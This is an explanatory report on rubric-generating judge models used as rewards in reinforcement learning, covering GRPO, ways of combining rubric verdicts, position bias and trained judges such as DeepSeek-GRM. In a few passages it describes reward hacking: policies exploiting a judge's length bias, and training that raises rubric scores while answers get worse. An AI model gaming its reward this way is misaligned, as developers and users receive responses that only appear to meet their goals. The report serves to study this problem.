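# Rubric-generating judge models as reward signals in reinforcement learning, and how rubric quality affects early training

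## Reinforcement learning when answers cannot be checked automatically

A rubric-based reward is a way to grade a language model's responses during training. For each prompt, one model writes a list of criteria (a rubric), a judge model scores the responses against it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring responses more likely. Developers use the method for advice, essays, medical explanations and other tasks where a program cannot check a response against a known correct answer. Its weakness is that both the criteria and the scores come from language models, which make mistakes.

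### Post-training and the policy

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across a very large collection of text. This makes it good at continuing text but poor at answering questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows how Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has had only this training, responds to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It gives George W. Bush's name, then continues with the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and notes on the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, answers in two sentences and stops.

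Lambert divides post-training, the training that comes after the first stage, into three methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers token by token. In preference fine-tuning, it learns from comparisons between responses. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it attempts problems and a program checks the results.

In reinforcement learning, the model under training goes by the name of the policy. The policy writes a response, a grader turns the response into a number, and the algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$. Lambert reduces the adjustment to one line:

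$$\Delta\theta \propto \Psi \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy gives to token $a$ after the text $s$, and the gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the direction in which to move the parameters to make that token more probable. $\Psi$ measures how good the outcome was, and the update makes the token more likely when $\Psi$ is positive and less likely when it is negative. So nobody has to write a model answer, but training needs a way to assign a sensible $\Psi$ to any response the policy writes.

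### Tasks with and without a checkable answer

Math answers are easy to check automatically because the training set stores the correct answer to each problem. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) defines the reward as 1 if the policy's answer is equivalent to the stored one and 0 otherwise. For code, the grader runs the program against test cases. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) notes that a reward for the final outcome cannot detect faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. But the grader gives the same response the same score every time, and prose style does not affect that score.

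A program cannot reliably check the answers to most of what people ask a language model, including some questions that look checkable. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a training prompt that asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with severe metabolic acidosis (his blood is too acidic) should receive in the first four hours. The textbook formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends about 150 because correcting the acidosis too fast is dangerous. A program that searched responses for the number 150 would pass one that reached it through an arithmetic error and fail a careful one that proposed a slightly different dose and explained why. The quality of the answer depends mostly on the explanation. Requests for an essay or for advice on a difficult conversation don't have a number to search for.

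### Preference pairs and scalar reward models

The older solution is to ask people which of two responses they prefer. Lambert gives the example of two replies to a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. One briskly tells the user to practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking it. The other acknowledges the stress, suggests doing one quick run-through and choosing the one or two points that matter most, and tells the user it is okay to rest. If an annotator marks the warmer reply as better, the two replies and the label form a preference pair.

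A preference label does not record why the annotator chose one response over the other. The annotator may have liked its sympathy, its more specific advice, or just its greater length. The label usually also omits the margin, meaning how strongly the annotator preferred that response. Lambert reports that when annotators rate responses from 1 to 5, the common practice is to keep only which response scored higher, so a 5 against a 2 counts the same as a 5 against a 4. Meta included the margin in the training objective for Llama 2 but dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing returns.

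A policy in training produces far too many responses for people to compare them all, so developers train a second model on the pairs to stand in for the annotators. This scalar reward model reads a prompt and a response and outputs one number, $r$. The usual version assumes that the probability of an annotator choosing response $c$ over response $r'$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

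$$P(c \text{ preferred to } r') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_c - r_{r'})}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model. Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, while a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response about a 73% chance and a gap of 2 about 88%. Training raises the score of the preferred response relative to the rejected one until these probabilities fit the labels as well as they can. The probabilities depend only on the difference between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes no predicted preference. A reward of 3.2 can therefore be judged good or bad only by comparing it with the reward for another response to the same prompt.

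The single number is also opaque. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) points out that a developer who sees a low score cannot tell what was wrong with the response. Gunjal and colleagues raise a more damaging problem, which is that preference-based reward models tend to rely on superficial features such as length, formatting and the habits of particular annotators. If longer replies won most of the comparisons, the reward model can use length to predict the labels, and the policy will learn to exploit this by writing longer replies (reward hacking).

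### Language models as judges

Human comparisons are also expensive. Lambert estimates that, as of 2026, each one costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while the same judgement from a model such as GPT-4o costs less than a cent. This is a reason to use a language-model judge, which is an ordinary language model instructed to grade responses. Lambert reproduces the judge prompt from MT-Bench, a chat benchmark. It lists qualities to consider (helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail), then asks for a short explanation followed by a verdict of A, B or a tie. It also tells the judge to ignore the order of the responses, their length and the names of the assistants, which suggests that these were expected to bias the verdict. To provide a reward, a judge can instead rate one response at a time. In one comparison condition, Gunjal and colleagues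 have the judge score each response from 1 to 10, then rescale the score to between 0 and 1.

A judge model can generate an explanation for its score, which a scalar reward model cannot, but the explanation may not give the real reasons for the score, and the training algorithm uses only the score. Lambert cites work showing that language models are inconsistent evaluators and rate their own responses above those of other models. He adds that judges tend to do worse than purpose-trained reward models on benchmarks built to test reward models. His rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while AI feedback has low noise and high bias. Noise here means variation that averages out over repeated grading, and bias means error that remains. The rule is a practitioner's summary rather than a measurement, and it is in some tension with the finding that language models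 are inconsistent evaluators. If it is roughly right, though, grading a response ten times with the same judge will not do much to correct the judge's worst errors.

A rubric tries to improve the judge by asking it smaller questions. Lambert prints one for a museum curator who wants five obscure artefacts for an exhibition on mysteries of the ancient world, each from a different culture and period, with a short account of its significance and origins. The rubric has ten criteria, five tagged as hard rules and five as looser principles. Slightly shortened, six of them are:

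- The response names exactly five distinct artefacts. (Hard rule)
- Each comes from a different culture and period. (Hard rule)
- Each has a brief description of its historical significance. (Hard rule)
- Each has a brief description of what is unexplained about its origins. (Hard rule)
- The response leaves out unnecessary or irrelevant detail. (Principle)
- The language is informative and stimulates curiosity. (Principle)

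A judge can count to five with little room for error, but deciding whether a sentence stimulates curiosity still takes a subjective judgement, if a narrower one. None of the ten criteria covers whether the artefacts are obscure, although the curator asked for obscure ones, so a list of the British Museum's best-known objects could in principle get full marks.

Some evidence suggests that splitting a judgment into a rubric's smaller questions helps judge models. Gunjal and colleagues took medical answers that practitioners had approved, made altered copies, and had judge models of several sizes score both versions. Every judge scored the approved answer higher more often with a rubric than without one, and the smallest judges improved most. However, the rubrics in the main test came from strong models that had seen a reference answer, so the result is weaker evidence about whether rubrics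 written by weak models would help weak judges.

### Group Relative Policy Optimization

With scores in hand, the training algorithm has to turn them into $\Psi$. The work on rubric rewards mostly uses Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An earlier algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains an additional model, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect, and then asks whether a response did better or worse than that. GRPO does without the additional model and compares each response with its siblings:

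1. Take a prompt and have the current policy write a group of $G$ outputs. DeepSeek used 64 per question; Gunjal and colleagues used 16.
2. Score every output, giving rewards $r_1, \ldots, r_G$.
3. Subtract the group's mean reward from each.
4. Divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the output's advantage.
5. Adjust the policy so that tokens in outputs with a positive advantage become more probable and tokens in outputs with a negative advantage less so.

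In symbols, the advantage of output $i$ is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

When the grader scores only whole outputs, every token in an output receives the same advantage, whether it belongs to a good sentence or a bad one. Two mechanisms limit how far step 5 changes the policy. The algorithm stops rewarding further change in a token's probability once the ratio of its new value to its old value passes a set limit. It also applies a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from a frozen reference copy.

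Suppose the policy writes four responses for the museum curator and the judge gives them rewards of 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. The mean is 0.5. The squared deviations are 0.16, 0, 0.01 and 0.09, which add up to 0.26. Dividing by the number of outputs, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does in its version of the formula, gives 0.065, whose square root is about 0.255.

| Response | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
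|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | +0.4 | +1.57 |
| B | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.39 |
| D | 0.2 | −0.3 | −1.18 |

Training pushes the policy towards A, away from D, slightly away from C, and learns nothing from B.

In GRPO, a judge that is uniformly strict or lenient on a given prompt does no harm. If it takes 0.1 off all four rewards, the advantages do not change. They also match the table exactly if the rewards are much closer together, at 0.54, 0.50, 0.49 and 0.47, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. A spread of 0.07 therefore has the same effect as a spread of 0.7, whether the small gaps reflect real differences in quality or a judge that would rank the responses differently if it graded them again.

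If all four rewards are identical, each deviation is zero. Implementers add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero, so every advantage is also zero. *RePO* (2025), a proposal for reusing earlier outputs in GRPO, notes that this happens most on prompts that are much too easy or much too hard, and when the policy's outputs have become too alike. In this report, "advantage collapse" means that the policy learns nothing from a whole group of responses for this reason.

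### When the grader is also a model

GRPO cannot distinguish a correct reward from a mistaken one. Suppose the judge mistakenly gives response D a reward of 0.9 instead of 0.2. D's advantage rises from −1.18 to +0.99. The group's mean also rises, so B's advantage drops from 0 to −0.77, and the policy moves away from B even though B's own reward was correct and has not changed. Such errors are rare with an answer key, but with a rubric they can arise in two ways, since the generator can write a poor criterion and the judge can misapply a good one. Shan and Shao therefore list the reliability of both models among the assumptions of any method that writes a new rubric for each prompt.

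How much this matters depends on which model does the grading. Lambert thinks developers generally do not need to train their own judge, because the leading models are already extensively trained for that task. He makes an exception for work that depends on a lot of private information. His advice is reasonable for developers who can afford to have a frontier model grade every response. It is less useful when the rubric generator or the judge is a small model that is still being trained, because the policy's first updates then depend on grades that may be little better than chance.

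A grader that starts out good can also become inadequate as training changes the policy. *DeepSeekMath* raises this problem for mathematics, where a trained reward model gave the scores. DeepSeek tried to address it by continuing to train the reward model on the policy's new outputs, with 10% of older data mixed in. DeepSeek could label those outputs by checking the final answers, but there is no such check for essays or medical advice. The rubrics could instead be updated together with the policy, though Shan and Shao warn that this risks feedback loops and drifting criteria.

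Training can be stable even when the reward does not measure what the developers wanted. For example, a judge that always gives the longer of two answers the higher score is consistent. A policy would train smoothly on its scores, without the erratic updates that an inconsistent judge produces, but it would learn to write long answers.

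## How a rubric is turned into a reward

GRPO needs one number for each response, but a rubric is a list of written criteria. Developers can convert these criteria into a number in several ways, and the choice of method can change what the policy learns even when the criteria stay the same.

### Criteria, weights and verdicts

A criterion is one requirement that a response can meet or fail. Its weight is a number for how much it matters. A verdict is the judge's decision on one criterion for one response, usually 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not. Gunjal and colleagues add up the weights of the criteria that a response meets, then divide by the total weight:

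$$r = \frac{\sum_{j} w_j c_j}{\sum_{j} w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$ and $c_j$ is the verdict on it.

Suppose a user asks which scan is best at finding a stone in the ureter, the tube between the kidney and the bladder. Gunjal and colleagues give their rubric generators instructions that include sample criteria for this question. The rubric below adapts three of them and adds a mistake to penalise. Its weights follow the scale in those instructions: 5 for an essential criterion, 3 or 4 for an important one, 1 or 2 for an optional one, and −1 or −2 for a "pitfall", meaning a common mistake.

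| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names non-contrast helical CT as the most sensitive scan | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Explains that CT detects stones of different sizes and compositions | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Is concise | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Recommends injecting contrast dye before the scan | −2 | 0 | 1 |
| **Weighted total** | | **8** | **4** |

The last criterion describes a fault, so a verdict of 1 on it costs response B two points.

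Dividing by the sum of all the weights can give a response more than full marks when some weights are negative. The four weights here add up to 7, so response A would score 8/7. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of how trainers combine rubric verdicts, divides by the sum of the positive weights only (here 9) and clips the result to between 0 and 1. Response A then scores 0.89 and response B scores 0.44.

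Gunjal and colleagues instead reword each pitfall for training so that avoiding the mistake earns points. The last criterion would become "Does not recommend contrast dye", with a weight of +2. Response A would then score 10/11, or 0.91, and response B 6/11, or 0.55. In GRPO the two conventions usually lead to the same advantages, because rewording adds 2 to every response's total and GRPO removes any constant or scale that all the responses share.

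The conventions give different results for very bad responses. A response that meets none of the positive criteria and recommends the dye has a total of −2, which clipping raises to 0, the same score as a useless but harmless response. With the reworded criterion, the first would score 0 and the second 0.18, so the policy could still learn that the harmless one is better.

A weighted sum also lets a response make up for a serious failure with minor successes. A response C that wrongly names ultrasound as the most sensitive scan, but is concise and mentions that CT detects stones of all sizes and compositions, would get 3 + 1 = 4 points, the same as response B. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) addresses this with a gate that sets the reward to zero if a response fails any essential criterion or only partly satisfies two or more of them. With the gate, response C would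 get zero and response B would keep its 0.44.

*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) similarly objects that a flat sum ignores how criteria depend on one another. For example, Response C earns three points for describing CT, but it sends the patient for a different scan, so the description is of little use to them.

### Explicit and implicit aggregation

The calculation above is an example of explicit aggregation, in which the judge gives a verdict on each criterion and a formula combines the verdicts. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the response together with the whole rubric and returns a single score. Gunjal and colleagues use the same 1-to-10 scale for this score as they do when the judge has no rubric. The rubric includes each criterion's intended importance, but nothing ensures that the score reflects it.

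Explicit aggregation takes more judging. The rubrics in Gunjal and colleagues' datasets average 7.5 criteria, and their policy writes 16 responses per prompt, so separate verdicts come to about 120 per prompt, compared with 16 scores for implicit aggregation. A developer can save much of this by requesting all the verdicts on a response in one call. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MatrixReward*, measured the saving in a system that compares responses in pairs. Judging one criterion per call took 112 calls for each group of eight responses. Judging all the criteria together took 28 calls and 74% fewer tokens, and the trained policy's average benchmark score fell only from 63.0 to 62.2. (They call the cheaper version "implicit", but it still returns a verdict for every criterion, so it is explicit in the sense used here.)

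Explicit aggregation takes more computation, but it lets a developer see which criteria a response failed and predict the effect of changing a weight. With implicit aggregation, a 6 might mean that the response missed an essential fact or that it was merely long-winded. The scale is also coarse. There are only ten possible scores, so if the judge scores sixteen responses, some of them must tie.

*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) shows that equally weighted criteria in an explicit sum can have unequal effects on the reward if the judge gives graded scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts, even when it correctly tells success from failure on each criterion. For example, if two criteria have the same weight and the judge gives 0.9 for success and 0.1 for failure on the first, but 0.6 and 0.4 on the second, meeting the first adds four times as much reward as meeting the second. Converting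 the scores to yes or no removes the imbalance but produces many ties.

### The Rubrics as Rewards experiments

Gunjal and colleagues trained policies in medicine and science, with about 20,000 prompts for each field. Two OpenAI models, o3-mini and GPT-4o, wrote the rubrics. For each prompt, the generator received the question, a reference answer from the source dataset, and instructions to write 7 to 20 criteria that a non-expert could apply without looking anything up. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and the judge was GPT-4o-mini. For explicit aggregation, the researchers set one weight for each category of criterion, such as 1.0 for essential criteria and 0.3 for optional ones.

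They compared these per-prompt rubrics with rewards that gave the judge less guidance. One used a fixed set of general principles for every prompt: the response should be correct, complete, concise and useful to the person asking. Another was a holistic score from 1 to 10 with no criteria. In the ureter example, the per-prompt rubric specifies which scan is the right answer, which is information the judge must already have when it uses the general principles or the holistic score. A further baseline gave the judge the reference answer and asked it to score the response from 1 to 10 by comparison.

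The medical test was a 1,000-question subset of HealthBench, a set of health questions with grading criteria written by clinicians. The science test was GPQA-Diamond, which consists of graduate-level multiple-choice questions.

| Reward used in training | HealthBench subset | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen2.5-7B) | 0.082 | 0.303 |
| None (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) | 0.236 | 0.360 |
| Holistic score | 0.249 | 0.341 |
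| Score by comparison with the reference answer | 0.316 | 0.378 |
| General principles, explicit | 0.247 | 0.349 |
| o3-mini rubrics, explicit | 0.256 | 0.333 |
| GPT-4o rubrics, explicit | 0.298 | 0.303 |
| o3-mini rubrics, implicit | 0.311 | 0.386 |
| GPT-4o rubrics, implicit | 0.319 | 0.366 |

In medicine, training with GPT-4o's rubrics and implicit aggregation produced a HealthBench score 28% higher than training with the holistic reward did. HealthBench also grades with rubrics, so it may favour policies that have learned to satisfy lists of criteria.

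Showing the judge the reference answer directly gave a score of 0.316, about the same as turning that answer into a rubric. A large part of the gain over the holistic score could therefore come from the information in the reference answer rather than from the rubric format. Rubrics had a clearer advantage in a smaller experiment that used HealthBench's own prompts for training, where they scored 0.359, compared with 0.317 for the reference comparison.

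General principles did no better than the holistic score in the main medical test. One would expect this if the judge's main difficulty is knowing the right answer, because a principle like "the response is correct" doesn't help with that. On the smaller HealthBench dataset, with implicit aggregation for both kinds of rubric, general principles scored 0.290 and per-prompt rubrics scored 0.372. Removing the weights from the per-prompt rubrics made almost no difference (0.376), so telling the judge how important each criterion was seems to have helped little.

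In medicine, implicit aggregation beat explicit aggregation with either model's rubrics, and it seemed less sensitive to which model wrote them. Switching from o3-mini's rubrics to GPT-4o's raised the score by 0.042 with explicit aggregation but by only 0.009 with implicit. This may be because a judge giving an overall score can use its medical knowledge when the rubric is weak, whereas a formula can use only the verdicts. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that judges balance the criteria for each prompt better than fixed weights do.

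The science results are too noisy to be conclusive. With GPT-4o's rubrics and explicit aggregation, the trained policy scored no higher than the untrained Qwen2.5-7B. But scores for the same model varied between repeated tests with a standard deviation of up to 0.05, about as large as many of the gaps in the table.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests aggregation more cleanly because it keeps the wording of the criteria fixed and repeats each training run three times. On physician-written criteria not used in training, a 4-billion-parameter policy trained on medical rubrics scored 26.0 with explicit aggregation and 36.7 with implicit aggregation. Implicit aggregation also did better in dialogue, but in science it recovered at most 3.2 points of what explicit aggregation had lost.

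Implicit aggregation trained the better medical policy in both studies. In the second, however, both ways of combining the verdicts lowered the policy's score on the physicians' criteria below the untrained model's 54.1, but raised its score on HealthBench's prompt-specific rubrics, the kind of target it had trained on.

### A checkable answer as a rubric with one criterion

Gunjal and colleagues claim that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is a special case of their method. If the weighted-sum formula has only one criterion, with a weight of 1, and a program judges it by comparing the response with the stored answer, the formula becomes the usual reward for a math problem.

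This is true of the formula, but adding criteria that only a language model can judge gives up the consistency of a program's verdicts.

Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues emphasise in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* that the additional criteria provide partial credit. A single yes-or-no criterion allows only two rewards, which makes advantage collapse more likely. The four criteria in the ureter example allow twelve different totals before clipping, and GRPO can learn from a group of wrong answers if some are less bad than others.

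In one condition of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the researchers merged each prompt's criteria into a single requirement that a response either met in full or failed. Advantage collapse then affected about two thirds of the groups.

### Comparing each response with a reference response

So far the judge has scored each response separately. Shen and colleagues argue that without a reference answer, such scores have no stable anchor, so a 7 may reflect different standards for different prompts. GRPO reduces this problem because it compares responses only within a prompt. But a judge can also be inconsistent between two responses to the same prompt. In that case, it may help to show the judge both responses and ask which better satisfies the rubric.

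Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, use this approach to train policies with a system called Rubric-ARM. For each prompt:

1. The rubric generator writes one rubric.
2. The policy writes a reference response by greedy decoding, which means taking the most probable token at every step.
3. The policy writes several more responses with random sampling (six in their experiments).
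4. The judge compares each sampled response with the reference response under the rubric and must choose a winner.
5. The judge repeats the comparison with the two responses in the opposite order.
6. The sampled response earns half a point for each comparison it wins.

If $\hat{o} = 0$ means that the judge chose the response shown first and $\hat{o} = 1$ that it chose the one shown second, the reward for sampled response $a$ is

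$$R(a) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mathbb{I}[\hat{o}_{\rightarrow} = 0] + \mathbb{I}[\hat{o}_{\leftarrow} = 1]\right)$$

The right arrow marks the comparison with the sampled response first, and the left arrow the one with the reference first. $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. There are four possible outcomes:

| Winner with the sampled response first | Winner with the reference first | Reward |
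|---|---|---|
| Sampled | Sampled | 1 |
| Sampled | Reference | ½ |
| Reference | Sampled | ½ |
| Reference | Reference | 0 |

Unlike the reference answers in Gunjal and colleagues' datasets, the "reference response" here comes from the policy itself and may be poor. It gives every sampled response the same point of comparison. It also changes as the policy improves, so a response that earned a reward of 1 early in training might earn 0 later.

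Suppose two of the six sampled responses earn 1, two earn ½ and two earn 0. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.41, so their advantages are +1.22, 0 and −1.22. A response that narrowly beats the reference gets the same reward as one that is far better, so the margin is lost, as it is with preference labels. If the reference response wins every comparison, advantage collapse occurs.

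A developer can get finer distinctions by comparing every sampled response with every other. Shen and colleagues do this separately for each criterion and count a tie as half a win. Eight responses make 28 pairs, so judging each pair in both orders takes 56 calls, even if each call covers the whole rubric. Comparing each response with a single reference, also in both orders, takes 16 calls.

They also tested whether comparing responses itself helps. When they replaced the pairwise verdicts with separate scores for each response and changed nothing else, the policy's average over four benchmarks fell from 63.0 to 57.9. Most of the drop came from AlpacaEval 2, where the score fell from 85.4 to 72.3. The same model served as judge in training and testing, so some of the advantage of pairwise verdicts may reflect that judge's preferences rather than better responses.

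### Why the judge compares each pair twice

Judges often show position bias, which *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) defines as a systematic tendency to prefer whichever candidate comes in a fixed position in the prompt, regardless of quality.

The order in which a judge sees two responses can greatly affect its accuracy. Xu and colleagues tested RRM-7B, a reward model that reasons before choosing, on pairs of responses to prompts with explicit instructions. Its accuracy was 29.6% with the responses in one order and 75.8% with the order reversed. These add up to about 105%, and a model that always chose the same position would have accuracies adding up to 100%, so position affected RRM-7B's verdicts on this benchmark far more than quality did. With random ordering, its accuracy was 51%, which is about chance. The accuracy of the judge in Rubric-ARM, which Xu and colleagues trained on pairs in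 random order, changed by an average of 1.3 percentage points across six benchmarks, compared with 22 for RRM-7B.

If a judge always chooses the first response and the trainer compares each pair only once, in random order, the rewards will be a random mixture of 0s and 1s. GRPO will turn them into large advantages unrelated to quality. Comparing each pair in both orders gives every response a reward of exactly ½, so the policy learns nothing from that group instead of learning from noise.

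A judge typically chooses correctly when one response is clearly better, but the order of the responses decides its verdict when the two are close. Judging each pair in both orders, and declaring a winner only if the verdicts agree, keeps the clear verdicts and turns many of the doubtful ones into ties. *Open Rubric System* (2026) applies this rule when it tests its judge on benchmarks. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) also forces the judge to choose each time and records a tie only when the two verdicts conflict. A tie score of ½ from such a system can therefore mean that the responses are equally good or that the judge could not tell which was better.

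Swapping leaves other biases untouched. A judge that prefers longer responses, for example, will choose the longer one in both orders.

Scoring responses one at a time does not avoid position bias either. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tests whether judges that choose a score from a list of described options favor certain positions in the list. With more than two options, swapping the order once is not enough to cancel such a preference. The paper proposes grading the response several times and rotating the list so that each score appears equally often in each position. Separate scoring is attractive because it needs fewer judge calls, and repeated grading gives up some of that advantage.

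## Judge models trained to write their own criteria

In Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, general-purpose models such as GPT-4o wrote the rubrics without specific training. Developers can also train a model to write criteria, usually on preference pairs. The label on a pair shows whether the verdict that followed from a rubric was right, but not whether the rubric was good.

Developers can arrange the training in three ways. They can train one model to write criteria for a prompt and then apply them, as in DeepSeek-GRM and RM-R1. They can train the rubric generator and the judge as separate models, as in Rubric-RM. Or they can have the policy write the rubrics used to grade its own work.

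### Criteria from untrained models

A small experiment at DeepSeek shows why training judges to write their own criteria might be worthwhile. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and Gemma-2-27B, an open Google model, to score responses with and without written criteria, which the paper calls "principles". The test items came from Chat Hard, a benchmark of difficult conversational prompts, and IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check. The better response is known on both benchmarks.

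| Judge and principles | Chat Hard | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, none | 76.1 | 56.0 |
| GPT-4o, its own | 75.9 | 55.6 |
| GPT-4o, filtered | 77.8 | 57.5 |
| Gemma-2-27B, none | 59.1 | 56.1 |
| Gemma-2-27B, its own | 64.0 | 55.8 |
| Gemma-2-27B, filtered | 68.0 | 57.3 |

To get the filtered principles, the researchers had GPT-4o write principles and scores four times for each item, then kept the principles that had led to the right answer. They conclude that a model's own principles barely help and that filtered ones help significantly. The first claim is too strong, since Gemma gained almost five points on Chat Hard from its own principles. The second needs a caveat because the filter used the labels of the test items. The filtered results therefore show how much good principles could help if someone could find them, not how well a judge would do on new items.

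### DeepSeek-GRM

DeepSeek-GRM-27B is a version of Gemma-2-27B trained to find such principles without seeing the label. It reads a prompt and one or more responses, then writes a set of principles, a critique of the responses, and a score from 1 to 10 for each response.

DeepSeek-GRM reads the responses before it writes its principles, whereas Gunjal and colleagues' generators were given only the question and a reference answer. DeepSeek-GRM can therefore write a criterion about a flaw that one of the responses actually has, but it can also more easily produce criteria that merely justify the response it was going to favor anyway.

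The supervised stage, which DeepSeek calls rejective fine-tuning, works as follows:

1. An existing model, DeepSeek-V2.5, judges each training item three times, writing principles and critiques as it goes.
2. The researchers discard every judgment that fails to give the best response the highest score. They also discard items that the model judged correctly all three times, because these are too easy.
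3. For some items, they put the right answer in the prompt and sample one more judgment, which they keep if its scores agree with that answer.
4. Gemma learns to imitate the surviving judgments, about 186,000 of them, alongside roughly 1.07 million general instruction examples.

Step 3 supplies judgments on items that the model could not otherwise get right. But Liu and colleagues noticed that the critiques in these hinted judgments sometimes contained shortcuts, especially on reasoning tasks. A model that has the answer doesn't need to check anything, so a model trained to imitate its judgments may learn to skip the checking.

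The reinforcement stage uses GRPO on 237,000 items, with the judge now in the position of the policy. It writes four judgments of each item, and each judgment receives the reward

$$\hat{r} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the best response has the strictly highest score} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

When an item has only one response, the score must match a known label instead.

Suppose three of the four judgments are right. The mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87, so each correct judgment has an advantage of +0.58 and the wrong one has −1.73. Each judgment's advantage applies to all its tokens, including the principles. Over many items, GRPO should therefore make the model more likely to write the kinds of principles that lead to correct verdicts.

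The signal is crude on any single item. Excellent principles followed by a careless critique get −1.73, and poor principles followed by a lucky guess get +0.58. Lucky guesses are common with only two responses to choose from.

DeepSeek also had trouble keeping this stage stable. It tried four strengths, from 0 to 0.08, for the penalty on moving away from the reference copy, and the strongest was the most stable. When the penalty was too weak, the judge tended to collapse on some parts of the benchmarks, such as ordinary chat, and to show biases towards other domains.

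The table gives average accuracy across four sets of reward-model tests.

| Training of the 27B judge | Average |
|---|---|
| General instruction data only | 66.1 |
| Rejective fine-tuning | 68.8 |
| Reinforcement learning without the filtered judgments | 68.7 |
| Both stages | 69.9 |
| Both stages, but no principles | 67.5 |

Either stage alone adds more than 2.5 points, but together they add only 3.8, which suggests that much of their benefit overlaps. Writing principles adds 2.4 points. The full model scored slightly higher than a scalar reward model that DeepSeek built from the same base (68.6) and slightly lower than GPT-4o (71.3).

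### Sampling several sets of principles

With random sampling, DeepSeek-GRM writes different principles each time it judges the same responses. The researchers exploit this by running it $k$ times, shuffling the responses before each run, and adding up the scores. If $S_{i,j}$ is the score of response $i$ in run $j$, the final score is

$$S_i^{*} = \sum_{j=1}^{k} S_{i,j}$$

For example, one run might emphasize accuracy and score two responses 8 and 5. A second might emphasize brevity and score them 6 and 7, and a third might give both a 7. A single run could have produced a tie or the opposite verdict, but the first response wins on total score, 21 to 19. Sums also make finer distinctions than single scores, because eight runs allow totals from 8 to 80.

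Average accuracy rose from 67.9 with one sampled run to 70.6 with eight and 71.0 with 32, a gain of 3.1 points. A single run with greedy decoding already scores 69.9, so 32 sampled runs improve on it by only 1.1 points.

It is also unclear how much of the gain from voting comes from varied principles. Going from one greedy run to eight votes improved the version that writes no principles by 0.5 points and the version that writes them by 0.7. Principles therefore help nearly as much in a single run as they do with eight votes.

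Choosing among the judgments worked better than adding more. DeepSeek trained a scalar "meta" reward model to predict whether a set of principles and its critique had led to a correct verdict. Summing only the 16 of the 32 runs that this model rated highest raised the average to 72.8.

Voting reduces noise but cannot supply knowledge that the judge lacks. In PPE Correctness, one of the test sets, the judge picks the correct one of two responses to a checkable task, so guessing would score about 50. DeepSeek-GRM scored 59.8 with one greedy run, 60.4 with 32 votes, and 91.6 when the researchers gave it a reference answer.

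Liu and colleagues also argue that extra runs can substitute for a larger model. On RewardBench, a standard set of pairs for testing reward models, the 27B judge scored 88.5 when voting over 32 runs, about the same as a 671B version with one run (88.4). The comparison was uneven because DeepSeek lacked the computing resources to give the larger judge any reinforcement learning and trained it on only 50,000 filtered judgments.

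All of these results measure agreement with known preferences. The paper leaves training a policy with DeepSeek-GRM to future work and names slow generation as an obstacle.

### RM-R1

*RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) also trains one model to write criteria and judge, but the model doesn't write a rubric for every task. It reads a prompt and two responses and first classifies the task as "chat" or "reasoning". For chat, it writes criteria with percentage weights, justifies them, compares the responses and picks a winner. For reasoning tasks such as math and code, it solves the problem itself and compares both responses with its own solution. This makes sense given the PPE Correctness result, since a criterion such as "the answer is correct" helps little if the judge cannot work out the answer.

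The supervised stage is distillation, in which a model learns to imitate the written reasoning of a stronger one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged just under 9,000 pairs of responses. About a quarter of its judgments were wrong, mostly on the harder chat tasks. The researchers gave the wrong judgments to OpenAI's o3 along with the correct answers, and o3 wrote corrected versions. This resembles DeepSeek's hinted sampling and carries a similar risk, because the verdict was fixed before o3 wrote the reasons.

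The reinforcement stage uses GRPO on about 64,000 more pairs, with seven judgments per pair. The reward is 1 if the model names the preferred response and −1 otherwise. As with DeepSeek-GRM, the reward does not depend directly on the rubric.

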